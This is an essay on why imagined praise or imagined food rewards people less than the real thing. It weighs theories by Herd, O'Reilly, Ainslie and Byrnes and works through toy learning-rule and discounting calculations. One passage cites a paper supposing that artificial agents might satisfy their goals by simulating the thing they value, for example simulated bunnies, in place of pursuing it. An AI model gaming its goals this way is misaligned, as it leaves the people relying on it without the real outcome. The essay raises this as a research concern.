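Suppose a colleague tells you that a scientist in another country has praised your work. You didn't see or hear the scientist, so you can only imagine them speaking, probably less vividly than in a good daydream. Most people would surely still enjoy this news more than a vivid fantasy of applause, which suggests that sensory strength doesn't determine reward.

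The mark would therefore have to attach to what a person believes. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, separate a perceptual level of reality monitoring from a cognitive one. In a lucid dream, for example, the surroundings feel real but the dreamer knows that they aren't. The experiments with stripes mainly test how real something seems to the senses, while whether approval satisfies seems to depend more on what the person knows.

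An everyday example suggests that belief itself affects reward. If you spend a happy morning with a letter praising your work, then learn that it was meant for someone else with the same name, most of the pleasure goes at once. The words and your memory of reading them are the same, nothing has changed in your mouth or gut, and you have had no time to learn from repeated experience that the letter leads to no further reward. Some of the change is disappointment, which is unpleasant in itself, but losing the belief probably also reduces the reward from rereading the letter.

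Belief would also separate plans from fantasies, which the single discount *d* could not do. If the toy agent weighted its 0.9 by how likely it thought the meal was, a meal it was about to cook would keep nearly all its value, while one it didn't intend to cook would keep almost none. People do seem to enjoy looking forward to a dinner that is in the oven more than picturing one they can't have.

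This version lacks a known route from belief to reward. In Byrnes's model, that route would have to run through the predictors, which could respond to whatever differs in the cortex between believing something and merely supposing it. But the predictors would probably have to learn that difference from how things turn out.

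## Third view: the brain learns that imagined rewards do not pay

Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who writes about AI alignment, thinks the brain learns the difference between imagined and real rewards through ordinary experience and needs no special safeguard. In a 2023 post on reinforcement learning (RL), *Human preferences as RL critic values*, he suggests that what people call their values are largely a critic's estimates of future reward. His evidence comes mostly from animals. Dopamine neurons signal whether things are going better or worse than expected. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet, these neurons start responding to the light and stop responding to the pellet. Herd extends this to people's most abstract ideas. He supposes that when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers a release of dopamine.

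Herd recognises that this could let imagination become its own reward, so the critic has to distinguish imagining freedom from making a plan that is likely to bring it about. He expects the critic to learn this fairly easily, because rodents learn something similar. If food follows a red light but never follows red and blue lights together, the animal stops expecting food when it sees both. In a person, the equivalent of the blue light would be whatever differs in the cortex when they plan something without going on to do it.

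Hunger can teach the brain not to overvalue imagined food. Someone who spends an afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be very hungry by evening, just like someone who spent it hunting where there was no game. Herd writes that in both cases the brain has to learn where it went wrong. He thinks the same happens with abstract values. A person who spends months arguing about freedom with strangers online, and ends up without a job or money, may come to value both the arguing and the concept of freedom less.

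### One daydream, one meal

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the standard rule for this kind of learning in 1972. Sosa, Mata-Luévanos and Buenrostro-Jáuregui set it out in *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission* (2021):

Δ*V* = α(λ − Σ*V*)

Here *V* is the value a cue has acquired as a sign of reward, and Δ*V* is how much that value changes on one occasion. λ is the reward that follows, which is zero if nothing comes. Σ*V* is the total value of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The error depends on the total, so the value of every cue present changes, including one that had no value before.

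Suppose the brain predicts reward by adding the values of whichever of two cues are present. The concept of food is present in both meals and daydreams, while the sign of imagining is present only in daydreams. Food starts with a value of 1.0, imagining starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. In a daydream, the predicted reward is 1.0 and the actual reward is 0, so the error is −1. Both cues drop by 0.2, which leaves food at 0.8 and imagining at −0.2. At the next real meal, only the food cue is present. The predicted reward is 0.8 and the actual reward is 1.0, so food rises by a fifth of the difference, to 0.84.

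If daydreams and meals keep alternating, the values change like this:

| | Food | Imagining | Imagined food (the total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| After one daydream | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| After the meal that follows | 0.84 | −0.20 | 0.64 |
| After ten daydreams and ten meals | 0.83 | −0.71 | 0.12 |
| After seventeen of each | 0.91 | −0.84 | 0.07 |
| In the long run | 1 | −1 | 0 |

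The value of real food falls to about 0.74 after the fourth meal and then recovers, while the value of imagined food keeps falling. After seventeen rounds, imagined food is worth slightly less than 0.07, so even the toy agent that fits ten daydreams into the time of one meal would get more reward from cooking.

The meals are essential for this result. An agent that only daydreams also stops finding it rewarding after about six attempts, but the values of its food and imagining cues approach 0.5 and −0.5. Its experience doesn't show which cue caused the disappointment, so it undervalues real food as well.

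Like the single discount *d*, the value of −1 applies to plans as well as fantasies, so it would cancel the appeal of a planned dinner. Adding a third cue for intending to act would fix this, since its value would rise to 1 and restore the planned dinner's value to 1. But the rule adds values together, so intending to do a tax return would get the same bonus as intending to cook. Similarly, imagining something neutral would be as unpleasant as a meal is pleasant. People don't generally dread using their imagination, so the brain probably learns about combinations, such as imagining food without intending to get it. It could then discount fantasies without discounting plans, but it might have to learn each combination separately.

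### Conditioned inhibition and blocking

Psychologists call a cue that predicts the absence of an expected reward a conditioned inhibitor. Mollick, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Correlates of Cued Reward Omission*, give the example of a broken kettle, which a tea drinker learns to associate with not getting tea. In Herd's proposal, the sign of idle imagining similarly predicts that the imagined reward won't come.

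To count as an inhibitor, a cue must reduce the response to another cue that predicts reward, and it must be slow to become a predictor of reward itself. Sosa and colleagues describe an experiment in which macaques learned that one stimulus predicted juice unless a second stimulus accompanied the first. The second stimulus also reduced the monkeys' licking and dopamine activity when it appeared with a different cue for reward. When it appeared alone, dopamine neurons fired less than normal.

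People can learn this too. Mollick and colleagues showed 19 people an abstract pattern that predicted orange juice three times out of four. Whenever a second pattern appeared with it, they got a tasteless solution instead. In a follow-up with money as the reward, people rated their expectation of reward much lower when the second pattern was present. In brain scans from the juice experiment, the habenula, which suppresses dopamine neurons in animals when an expected reward fails to come, was more active for the second pattern, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

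Herd called the blue light a "blocker", which caused some confusion because blocking is a different effect. In blocking, an animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together, still with food. The light already predicts the food completely, so there is no prediction error and the animal learns nothing about the tone. *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) demonstrated blocking in dopamine neurons.

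An inhibitor has a negative value, but a blocked cue has a value of 0, so imagined food would still be worth 1.0 if imagining were a blocked cue. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* also reports a difference in experiments. Dopamine neurons do not respond when no reward follows a blocked cue, because the animal never expected one. They respond strongly to an unexpected reward after an inhibitor, because the animal had learned to expect nothing. Herd's example of red and blue lights describes inhibition, so his argument still holds even though he mislabels it.

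### O'Reilly's objection and Herd's reply

Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist who had worked with Herd and on the juice experiment, objected in the comments that Herd had conflated the problem of whether a critic can learn new abstract values at all with the problem of how it tells reality from imagination. He didn't see how blocking solved either problem, and asked Herd what the blocker was supposed to be.

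O'Reilly's larger worry was that a critic that can come to value anything would be too easy to short-circuit, and that any flaw would quickly get out of control, much as heroin addiction does. The only good solution he could see was to ground the critic in basic survival needs. He also liked the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea that built-in motives to socialize and share provide the fixed values behind most of people's open-ended behavior. He cited solid evidence that humans and chimpanzees differ strongly in these motives, so they could plausibly be innate.

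But he saw a danger in social motives too. People can form a "mutual admiration society" in which they keep rewarding one another with approval that no longer depends on anything else. He thought this produced cults of all kinds, although they inevitably end when they conflict strongly enough with survival.

Herd replied that he completely agreed with this last point and had based his own explanation on it. A brain clever enough to value something several steps removed from food is also clever enough to learn when that thing won't lead to food. He suggested that cortical activity representing planning without doing, or some other sign that separates reality from imagination, could block the reward. Simulated experiences are also weaker than real ones, and he thought this might be enough to tell them apart. At the least, it should give real rewards and punishments more influence.

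This answers O'Reilly's request for a blocker reasonably well, though it only offers candidates. It also relies on the second view, since the critic can't learn to discount a daydream unless something in the brain distinguishes it from a plan or a real event. The claim that imagination is weaker gives Herd's case less support. It sounds like a built-in safeguard, which his proposal was supposed to do without, and in the toy case even a weak reward from daydreaming could win because daydreams are quick.

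Herd also argued that any creature that chooses by estimating value faces the same problem, whether or not dopamine is involved. He thinks dopamine probably is involved, partly because he remembers a finding that dopamine neurons fire about once a second in rodents exploring a new cage with no food or company available. He hadn't checked the paper, and said he would change his mind if he had misremembered the finding.

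Herd and O'Reilly were more pessimistic in an earlier paper with Read and colleagues, *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. They considered artificial agents that, like people, acquire new goals by association with old ones. An agent that valued fluffy bunnies might simulate them to avoid looking after real ones. They thought this would be difficult to prevent, because a simulation can be made almost arbitrarily similar to the real thing, and value that spreads by association will spread to the simulation too. They proposed defining goals so carefully that no simulation could meet them.

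Herd's later proposal is compatible with value spreading this way at first, as long as experience then corrects it. But correction requires a cue that differs between the real thing and the copy. A very good simulation might have almost none of the many cues that distinguish a daydream from the real thing.

### How soon the correction comes

The brain can't learn much about the daydream from evening hunger, because the hunger comes hours after the daydream began, and someone who answered email all afternoon would be just as hungry. The brain can learn that the daydream was useless only by comparing it with afternoons that did produce food. Most of the experiments Herd relies on involve short, easy predictions, such as predicting that the pellet will come three seconds after the red light.

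In Byrnes's model, a correction could come well before the person got hungry. The critic learns nothing while the daydream stays the same. But if the phone rings and the person starts thinking about work, the critic's estimate of reward falls, and it lowers the value of the thought that came just before. After enough repetitions, the critic would learn that the daydream doesn't lead to reward. This wouldn't work if the person drifted from the meat to an equally pleasant thought, because the estimate wouldn't fall.

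Foresight could also help. In another exchange under the post, Herd says he avoids heroin, though he has never taken it, because he can predict the life that would follow and his critic rates that life very badly. Someone could likewise stop daydreaming because they realised it would leave them without dinner. But this only works if they think of the consequences. Herd accepts that if the consequences of heroin don't occur to a person, they decide based on the critic's prediction that the drug will feel wonderful.

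The correction also has to be reliable. People often think about food shortly before they eat, so a critic could wrongly learn that thinking about food produces it. In the two-cue example, if a meal happens to follow three daydreams in ten, the learned value of imagined food settles at an average of 0.3, which is far too high to stop the toy agent. A better critic would learn that lunch comes at noon whether or not anyone daydreams about it, but it would need mornings without daydreams to do so. Hunger also matters. Sosa and colleagues suggest that a missing reward shouldn't much disturb someone who is full, so such a person might learn little from a daydream about cake.

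People rarely get such a clear correction when they imagine approval, but what they learn from imagining food might carry over. In the macaque experiment, the inhibitor worked even with a cue it had never appeared with before. If a sign of idle imagining worked the same way, someone who had learned that imagined meals bring no food would discount imagined praise too. However, the reward in the experiment was always juice, so the result doesn't show that this learning transfers from one kind of reward to another.

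A rat experiment that Sosa and colleagues describe suggests that such transfer may be limited. The rats heard one sound after one reward and a different sound after another. Later, each sound steered them away from the lever for the reward it had followed and towards the lever for the other reward. This conflicts with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which predicts that the sounds should become signs that rewards in general are unlikely.

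For imagined praise, it seems to matter a good deal whether approval is innately rewarding or gets its value from the food and shelter that other people provide, though Herd doubts that it matters much here. If approval is valuable only because of what it brings, praise that never leads to anything useful should gradually lose its appeal, even when it is real. A mutual admiration society would then weaken long before its members went hungry. If approval is innately rewarding, the members' praise for one another is a reward each time, so the brain has no error to correct until some other need intervenes.

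An innate approval drive that responds to thoughts creates a further difficulty. In the rule, λ comes from outside and is set to zero after a daydream. But if the drive issues a reward of 0.2 when someone imagines being admired, then λ is 0.2. The critic would correctly learn that imagining admiration produces a reward of 0.2, and further practice would not bring the value down to zero.

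## Fourth view: reward that is always available wears out

Imagining admiration might become less rewarding each time a person does it, even when the critic has no error to correct. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1990s that this is what limits imagination. He thinks daydreams disappoint mainly because people can have them whenever they like.

*Uncertainty as Wealth* (Ainslie, 2003) argues that emotions are less like reactions to events, as most theories treat them, than like behaviours people learn because having them is rewarding. Actors, for example, learn to summon real feeling by recalling emotional memories. If the memory were just a conditioned trigger, like a bell that used to come before food, it should lose its effect as the actor kept recalling it without the original event. Instead, the feeling comes more easily with practice. Actors also get paid and applauded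 for this, so the emotion may not be its own reward. Still, if people can produce pleasant feelings at will, they are in much the same position as the toy agent. Ainslie compares their emotions to the keys of a piano that is always within reach, and asks how they decide when to play.

### Appetite has to build up

He answers that reward depends on appetite, by which he means any readiness to be rewarded, including curiosity, suspense and longing. Waiting builds appetite and enjoyment uses it up. He thinks the reward grows more than in proportion to the wait, because otherwise nobody would gain anything by working up an appetite.

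If imagined rewards diminished with repetition, the toy agent would eventually stop daydreaming and cook. Suppose each daydream about a meal brings half as much reward as the one before. The first is worth 0.9, the second 0.45, and the next ten together about 0.45. The real meal still nets 0.7, which is more than those ten daydreams combined, so the agent cooks after the second daydream.

In *Grasping the Impalpable*, Ainslie (2013) distinguishes two ways a reward can wear out. A person who is tired of solitaire may enjoy it again after a rest, but a joke never fully recovers, because the listener has learned how it ends. In Herd's proposal, learning what to expect corrects the brain's mistakes about imagined rewards. Ainslie argues that the same kind of learning also uses up rewards people would like to keep, because people start to feel the pleasure in advance, when they have little appetite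 for it.

### Why people don't wait

A sensible daydreamer would wait until the appetite was strong. Ainslie thinks people fail to do this because they overvalue whatever is close. He describes the value of a delayed reward with a hyperbola:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay, *k* measures impatience, and *V* is how strongly the reward attracts the person now.

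Suppose that once an hour someone considers whether to picture a crowd applauding them. The daydream brings 1 unit of reward after an hour without it and 4 units after two hours, and *k* is 4 per hour. Just after one daydream, the prospect of having the next in an hour is worth 0.2 and the prospect of having it in two hours is worth 0.44, so the person plans to wait two hours. After the first hour, daydreaming immediately is worth 1 and waiting another hour is worth 0.8, so the person daydreams. This uses up the appetite, and the same thing happens every hour. The person gets 1 unit an hour, when waiting would have brought 4 units every two hours.

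Economists usually assume that value falls exponentially, by the same proportion for each hour of delay. In that case, people wouldn't change their minds as a reward came closer. Ainslie concludes that they would wait for the best moment, but they wouldn't if they were impatient enough. Someone for whom each hour of delay removes 80% of a reward's value would also choose the early daydream, but would have planned to all along. So a hyperbolic fall in value explains why people break their own plans to wait, but strong impatience with either pattern is enough to make them use up their appetite early.

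There is good evidence that preferences reverse in this way. People and animals often choose a larger, later reward over a smaller, earlier one when both are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it is about to arrive. According to Picoeconomics, Ainslie's website, some pigeons learned to make a response that committed them to the larger reward. The explanation is more controversial. In *Models of preference reversals and personal rules* (2005), Arló-Costa argues that other theories of choice seem to explain the reversals at least as well. Ainslie replied in *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005) that he considered the evidence for hyperbolic discounting overwhelming. When 26 commentators discussed his work in 2021, Ainslie found no apparent disagreement among them that people discount hyperbolically. Some of them, though, thought his predictions could also come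 from treating delay as a kind of risk.

This dispute matters for daydreams because a daydream will almost certainly still be available in an hour. Chan and Toyoizumi (2025) assume that a delayed reward might never arrive, and explain the reversals by people's wish to avoid large unpleasant surprises. If people are impatient mainly because delayed rewards are risky, they have little reason to hurry a daydream. Ainslie's explanation would then work only if people carry their impatience over from riskier rewards.

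Ainslie also has to explain why people can't just discipline themselves. They can often limit what they eat by keeping biscuits out of the house, but they can't put a thought out of reach, and trying not to think ahead tends to fail, like trying not to think about white bears. A strict rule doesn't help much either, because someone who resolves to daydream only at six o'clock will start looking forward to it at five. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he calls this a central human paradox, since willpower depends on regular, clear steps, which make rewards easier to anticipate.

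### Events that nobody can order up

People can avoid the problem by tying their feelings to events they don't control. Rare events give appetite time to build, and surprising ones prevent people from using it up beforehand. Ainslie cites a finding by Mellers and colleagues that a gamble's outcome has more emotional impact when it was less likely. He also cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which people enjoyed an unexplained gift more than one explained immediately.

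Ainslie's main example is solitaire, because the player has no money or reputation at stake. The player begins with a slight interest, which grows as the cards turn out well or badly. You can't rush this, and you couldn't make yourself find the next card intensely important even if someone offered you a million dollars. A player who is about to lose can still win by making one illegal move. But a player who is willing to cheat can win at any time, so the game soon stops being interesting. He thinks that players learn this from experience, and that young children learn the same thing about fantasy.

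Praise fits this pattern well. A real compliment is fairly rare, often comes as a surprise, and depends on someone who could have said nothing. An imagined compliment is available all day, and you know the wording because you made it up. A novel is also imaginary, but the author has decided what happens to the heroine, and readers who skip to the last page spoil the suspense for themselves. Ainslie compares the money in gambling to what film-makers call a MacGuffin, an object that gives the characters something to chase. The chance of winning money makes the bets seem worthwhile, but he thinks most of the reward comes from the suspense.

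The theory also distinguishes plans from fantasies. Ainslie (2007) argues that how strongly an imagined future moves people depends more on its uniqueness than on its accuracy. A dinner you have arranged for Friday stands out from the other dinners you could imagine. Real tasks are also good occasions for feeling because people can't easily change the rules when things go badly.

Ainslie finds some support in an experiment by Hsee and colleagues. Students could hand in paperwork nearby or at a place 15 minutes' walk away, and they received a chocolate either way. When the distant place offered a different kind of chocolate, most of them walked there, even though students had rated the two kinds equally. Those who walked were happier than those who stayed idle. Ainslie infers that even a flimsy reason can make an activity rewarding. But the students chose whether to walk, so the walkers may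 have been more cheerful to begin with.

### Imaginary worlds with strict rules

If Ainslie is right, a fantasy with strict rules should stay satisfying for longer than one the person can change at will. The first three views give no reason to expect this difference. Neither kind of fantasy provides food, the brain could mark both as imaginary, and it should learn from experience that neither leads to a meal.

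Ainslie's clearest illustration comes from a novel by Robert Coover. J. Henry Waugh, a lonely accountant, runs an imaginary baseball league and settles everything in it by rolling dice. He becomes deeply attached to one of his players, and then makes a rare throw that, under the rules, means the player dies. Waugh desperately wants to cheat, and the crisis takes over his life. The rolls have no consequences outside his head, but they matter to him because he has always accepted the results.

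Waugh is fictional, but real games and novels offer similar evidence. Video games hold people's attention for hours or days, and readers follow characters for hundreds of pages while knowing that they don't exist. Most people would find it hard to entertain themselves for as long with a story they made up as they went along.

However, games and novels may last longer because they also supply pictures, words and other people's ideas. Solitaire is a cleaner case, but the second view could also explain the difference between winning fairly and cheating, since only the fair win really happens. A better test would be to have people run the same imaginary league, with half of them rolling dice for the results and the other half choosing them, and see which group got bored first.

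Repetition doesn't always reduce enjoyment. Raymond Dodge, a psychologist whose 1917 work Ainslie builds on, noticed that people can enjoy great music and literature more each time they return to them. Ainslie suggests that such works are too complex or subtle for anyone to anticipate completely. This explanation is plausible for a symphony, but less so for the simple bedtime story that a child wants every night.

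### Real praise on demand

The theory also predicts that real praise should become less rewarding if people can get it whenever they want. As evidence, Ainslie cites narcissists, who choose undemanding friends and weaker competitors, take on only tasks sure to succeed, and then complain of boredom. He calls this a natural experiment, but it isn't a very good one, because praise from people they look down on may never have been worth much to them, and people who bore easily may be more likely to live this way.

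Rereading a letter of praise is a better everyday example. The tenth reading gives less pleasure than the first, although the letter is just as real and the reader believes it just as firmly, so belief alone can't explain the decline. But the pleasure also disappears at once if the reader learns that the letter was meant for someone else, which repetition can't explain. Ainslie could say that the letter then no longer stands out from compliments the reader might invent, much as a win loses its value once the player has cheated. That seems reasonable, but it makes his theory depend on belief as well as rarity.

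It also shows how easily the theory can accommodate a case that seems not to fit. *Problems with internalization* (2005), a commentary on *Breakdown of Will*, objects that Ainslie makes his ideas harder to test by basing them on processes inside the mind instead of observable behaviour. Nobody can directly measure an appetite for praise, and if researchers infer it from how much someone enjoys praise, they can't then use it to explain the enjoyment. Ainslie himself wrote in 2003 that he did not claim to have experimental support for his model of emotion, and *Intertemporal bargaining in habit* (2017) accepts that its central processes are hard to study in controlled experiments.

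He leaves unsettled how many separate appetites there are, which matters for the puzzle. He thinks that the main emotions tire separately, so each has its own appetite, but he says there are almost no practical ways to tell other appetites apart. If there are many, someone could drift from one daydream to another, as from the cake to the blanket, and return to the first when its appetite had recovered. The theory rules out daydreaming all day in this way only if fantasies share an appetite or their appetites recover slowly. He allows that some people are especially prone to fantasy, so compulsive daydreaming is an important test of the theory.

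### Where hunger doesn't fit

Ainslie treats food as a different kind of reward because it depends on stimuli the brain is hardwired to find rewarding. Appetite still matters, and Ainslie (1992) says in *Picoeconomics* that getting ready to enjoy something is especially important for concrete rewards. But food doesn't need to be surprising. A person can enjoy the same porridge every morning because hunger returns each day.

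Imagining food can reduce the desire for it, as Morewedge and colleagues found with cheese. But signals from the body explain much better than overuse why imagined meals don't satisfy. If overuse were the main reason, the first imagined meal after a long fast should satisfy, because the person has plenty of appetite and hasn't yet reduced it by imagining food. In fact, the person is still hungry afterwards.

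Praise raises a similar problem. Someone who hasn't received or imagined a compliment for a month should have a strong appetite for one, yet a real compliment would still please them far more than an imagined one. Ainslie could reply that adults have used fantasy since early childhood and have worn it out in a way a month's rest can't repair. If so, small children should get much more from imagined praise than adults do. If they don't, imagined praise must be weaker than real praise from the start.

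## Fifth view: imagined approval does reward, but weakly

Byrnes agrees that imagined praise is weaker than real praise from the start, but he thinks it does reward people. In November 2025 he gave the name "Approval Reward" to the signals that make it pleasant when friends or people we look up to seem to feel good about us or what we are doing, and unpleasant when they seem to feel bad about us. He thinks picturing their reaction also sets off a reward signal, a "faint echo" of the one we get from impressing them in person.

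A person can get this weak reward with almost no effort, by briefly turning their attention to how they look to others. Byrnes calls this an addiction that nearly all humans share. He wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. If he is right, people already do much of the self-rewarding that the puzzle assumes they don't do, and we still need to explain why they bother to seek real approval.

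### Seeing oneself through a friend's eyes

Suppose Tom's friends like baggy jeans. When Tom wears a pair, he briefly imagines how they would react if they saw him, and this feels good. Byrnes thinks pride is often this feeling. If Tom mocks a stranger's skinny jeans, he feels proud again, because he imagines his friends enjoying it. He will probably tell them about it later and get their actual approval too.

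Tom's pride differs from a daydream about applause because it depends on what he is really doing. While he is wearing skinny jeans, he can't think that he is wearing baggy ones, any more than Byrnes can think he is looking at a cat on his empty desk, so Tom has to change into the baggy ones to feel proud of his jeans. This goes a little beyond what Byrnes writes, but it would explain how people could reward themselves by imagination all day and still get things done. It doesn't explain what limits someone who pictures an ovation for a speech they will never give.

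Byrnes thinks the same habit affects which desires people regard as their own. Someone may enjoy both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers, they will probably think of walking as what they really want and of reading as a weakness, and the reverse if their friends admire readers. Byrnes now thinks this happens because picturing yourself doing something tends to bring up how it looks to others, so the desires other people admire feel better when you reflect on them. He used to think that people simply talked themselves into having admirable desires.

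He also uses Approval Reward to explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. If Alice could deceive her friend Bob without getting caught, she would still feel some reluctance, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which someone caught her. Being sure that Bob will never find out doesn't immediately remove the feeling, just as someone sitting on a sealed box may stay nervous about the spider inside.

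A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that private guilt seems to be a response to having done wrong, with no need for an imagined audience. Byrnes's own experience partly supports the reader. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he writes that he worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind. Yet he will readily disagree with people in public, knowing they will think less of him, as long as he is confident he's right. He concludes that he mainly cares about living up to his image of himself as honest and correct. An imagined audience could still explain this, but it would have to be made up of people other than those he is dealing with.

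### The proposed circuit

Hardwired circuits can't read a learned thought such as "Zoe is pleased with me". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024, revised 2026) proposes a way around this. Suppose Tom's colleague Zoe walks up to him and says hello.

Tom's innate detectors for faces, voices and touch respond to Zoe and trigger what Byrnes calls the "social attention reflex". In the 2024 version, he described it as a flag that means "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species). A predictor also learns to trigger the reflex, so the reflex can fire when Tom is only thinking of Zoe.

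The reflex then allows a very brief simulation of Zoe's feelings. When Tom attends to his own body, his concepts of feelings, such as "pleased" or "in pain", have to match what his body is doing. The reflex breaks this connection for a fraction of a second, and the concepts instead match the rest of his thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she is smiling, "pleased" becomes active, because Tom has learned that smiling goes with pleasure. A predictor that learned to recognise Tom's pleasure now responds to Zoe's. Because the reflex is on, the hardwired circuits treat the predictor's output as information about her.

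A friend-or-enemy setting in Tom's brain then determines how Zoe's feelings affect him. If it is set to friend, her pleasure rewards him and her displeasure punishes him. If it is set to enemy, the reverse happens. Finally, bodily arousal, a jump in alertness that can come and go within half a second, multiplies the reward or punishment. Tom may like his neighbour and his boss equally, but his boss's mood affects him more because dealing with his boss feels more important.

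Roughly, then,

*R* = *s* × *f* × *a* × *p*

where *R* is the reward, *s* is how strongly the reflex fires, *f* is positive for friends and negative for enemies, *a* is arousal, and *p* is how pleased the other person seems.

The formula doesn't require Zoe to be pleased with Tom in particular, and Byrnes argues that it doesn't need to. The circuit is most active when someone makes eye contact with Tom or tries to get his attention, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about him. Tom therefore learns to want people to feel good about him. When the circuit fires at other times, he learns to want them to feel good in general, which is compassion.

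Byrnes acknowledges that much of this is conjecture. He is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the simulation, and much less confident about the circuit as a whole, which he calls oversimplified at best. He guesses that the reflex and the friend-or-enemy setting are somewhere in the hypothalamus, but nobody has identified neurons for either. He suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its signals to the cell groups that receive them, and studying those groups one by one.

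The animal evidence Byrnes cites is suggestive at most. A 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues found that rats free other rats from restraints only when the two are on friendly terms. Byrnes accepts that this needn't involve simulated feelings, since rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

### Why a present admirer counts for more

The formula suggests why imagined praise would reward only weakly. When Zoe praises Tom in person, her face and voice keep setting off the reflex, perhaps once a second or more. Her gaze raises his arousal, and he can see that she is pleased. As an invented example, let *s*, *a* and *p* all be 1, with *f* also 1 because she is a friend. When Tom only imagines the praise, suppose that *s* falls to 0.5, *a* to 0.3 and *p* to 0.5. Because the formula multiplies the inputs, the reward falls to 0.075, less than a tenth of the original, even though no single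 input fell that far.

Byrnes's answer to another reader suggests why each input would be weaker. If a spider once jumps out at you from an exercise bike in a dark basement, the predictor then treats the bike, the basement and the darkness each as weak evidence of danger. A different bike in a bright gym shares only one of these features, so you may feel nothing. An imagined Zoe also shares some features with the real one but lacks her voice and gaze. Byrnes also thinks real encounters generally produce stronger reactions than anticipating them does.

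In a partly made-up example from Byrnes, an eight-year-old boy begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult watches and tells him plainly that it wasn't interesting, but the boy beams with joy. Byrnes thinks the boy's brain attributes his own excitement to the adult. The reward seems to be large, even though only the adult's attention is real and the approval is imaginary.

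The multiplier also implies that imagined praise from someone important can be more rewarding than real praise from someone less important. Byrnes describes a nine-year-old who longed to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. If the younger child's praise produces arousal of only 0.05, the reward is 0.05 even in person, less than the 0.075 from imagining praise by someone important. This implication seems plausible.

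Eye contact can't be essential, because Byrnes notes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, and he includes voices and touch among the triggers. The letter of praise is a bigger difficulty, as it was for the first view, because it provides none of these triggers. Byrnes could say that a real letter causes more arousal than an imagined one because more is at stake, such as a possible job offer or friendship. But the stakes only seem higher because the reader believes the letter is real, so the circuit needs some way to respond to belief, which the second view also lacked.

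### How much the examples show

The figure of 10,000 a day is a guess, because nobody has measured how often people imagine themselves through others' eyes. It would mean about once every six seconds over sixteen waking hours. At 0.075 each, 10,000 echoes would add up to the reward from 750 moments of praise in person, so the weakness of the echo can't by itself explain why people want real praise too. A more important reason is that imagined and real approval rarely compete. The toy agent had to choose between a daydream and a meal, but Tom can imagine how Zoe sees him while he works on something that will impress her.

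Byrnes's best evidence for the habit is the strong urge he gets to reread one of his blog posts after someone important to him compliments it. He eventually realised that with each paragraph he was imagining that person reading and liking it. He finds the example useful because rereading his own posts is such a waste of time that the urge needs an explanation.

There are simpler explanations, though. The compliment was itself a reward, so his brain may just have learned to value the post that came before it, with no imagined reader involved. And if he is imagining a reader, it is one who really did like the post, so he is closer to remembering a compliment than to inventing one.

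The same problem arises with Tom's jeans. He might feel good in them because people have complimented him on them before. We could tell the two explanations apart if Tom learned that his friends had just stopped liking baggy jeans. If his pride depends on imagining their reaction, it should drop as soon as he pictures them seeing him. If it comes from past compliments, it should fade more slowly, as he wears the jeans without getting any more.

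Pride may also begin with the activity itself. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes Bob, who loves wine and becomes proud of his knowledge of it. Byrnes suggests, though he says he is still hazy on the details, that Bob comes to admire anyone who gets excited about wine and then imagines those people approving of him. Byrnes's examples don't rule out that Bob simply enjoys being good at something he loves.

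Experiments may not settle the matter soon. A reader of *Social drives 1* proposed testing whether stage fright grows with the number of people visibly looking at the performer. Byrnes replied that he could explain either result of a similar test, because looking at the audience's eyes might cause stage fright, but stage fright might also make performers avoid looking. This kind of evidence therefore can't count for or against his theory. Researchers could check at least one of his predictions, that people whose bodies react weakly, such as thrill-seekers, tend to care more about status relative to compassion. He hadn't looked into this, and he doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

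### Why the echo neither fades nor takes over

If Tom imagines Zoe's approval thousands of times when she isn't there, we might expect his brain to learn that the thought means nothing. Byrnes presumes that something like this happens with the exercise bike, and that the fear goes away after enough bikes without spiders.

His circuit contains a partial answer. The predictor that recognises pleasure learns only while Tom is attending to his own body. It still works when he thinks about Zoe's feelings, but it doesn't learn then, so imagined smiles can't train it to ignore the concept "pleased". The 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives a toy example of a predictor that also stops learning during visual imagination. If the predictors for the reflex and for arousal work like this too, nothing Tom imagines will make the echo fade. The critic won't unlearn it either, because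 each echo is a real reward signal.

But then only real encounters can keep the predictors accurate, and it is unclear how often people need them. Byrnes discusses this through an imaginary argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks pride needs occasional real approval to correct it, and points out that people without social contact do start to think and behave strangely. The optimist replies that this may depend on some setting that varies, and they don't resolve the question.

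One reader thought that someone who saw no faces for months should start to lose these reactions. Byrnes said his theory makes no firm prediction about this. Adults can remember things from decades ago, so the concepts that the predictors use as inputs must change very slowly. His account is therefore compatible with these reactions lasting for either months or decades without company.

The opposite worry is that the habit should grow until people do little else, like the toy agent. A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argued that the brain must tell real feelings from imagined ones very precisely, or "humans would be reward-hacking all day". Byrnes answered that the usual limit on thoughts applies, so someone who knows that their friend Sally is unhappy can't directly think that she is happy. He added that wishing to believe it doesn't overlap in the right way with believing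 it. He declined to explain why because he doesn't want to discuss the relevant details of brain algorithms publicly, so others can't assess this step.

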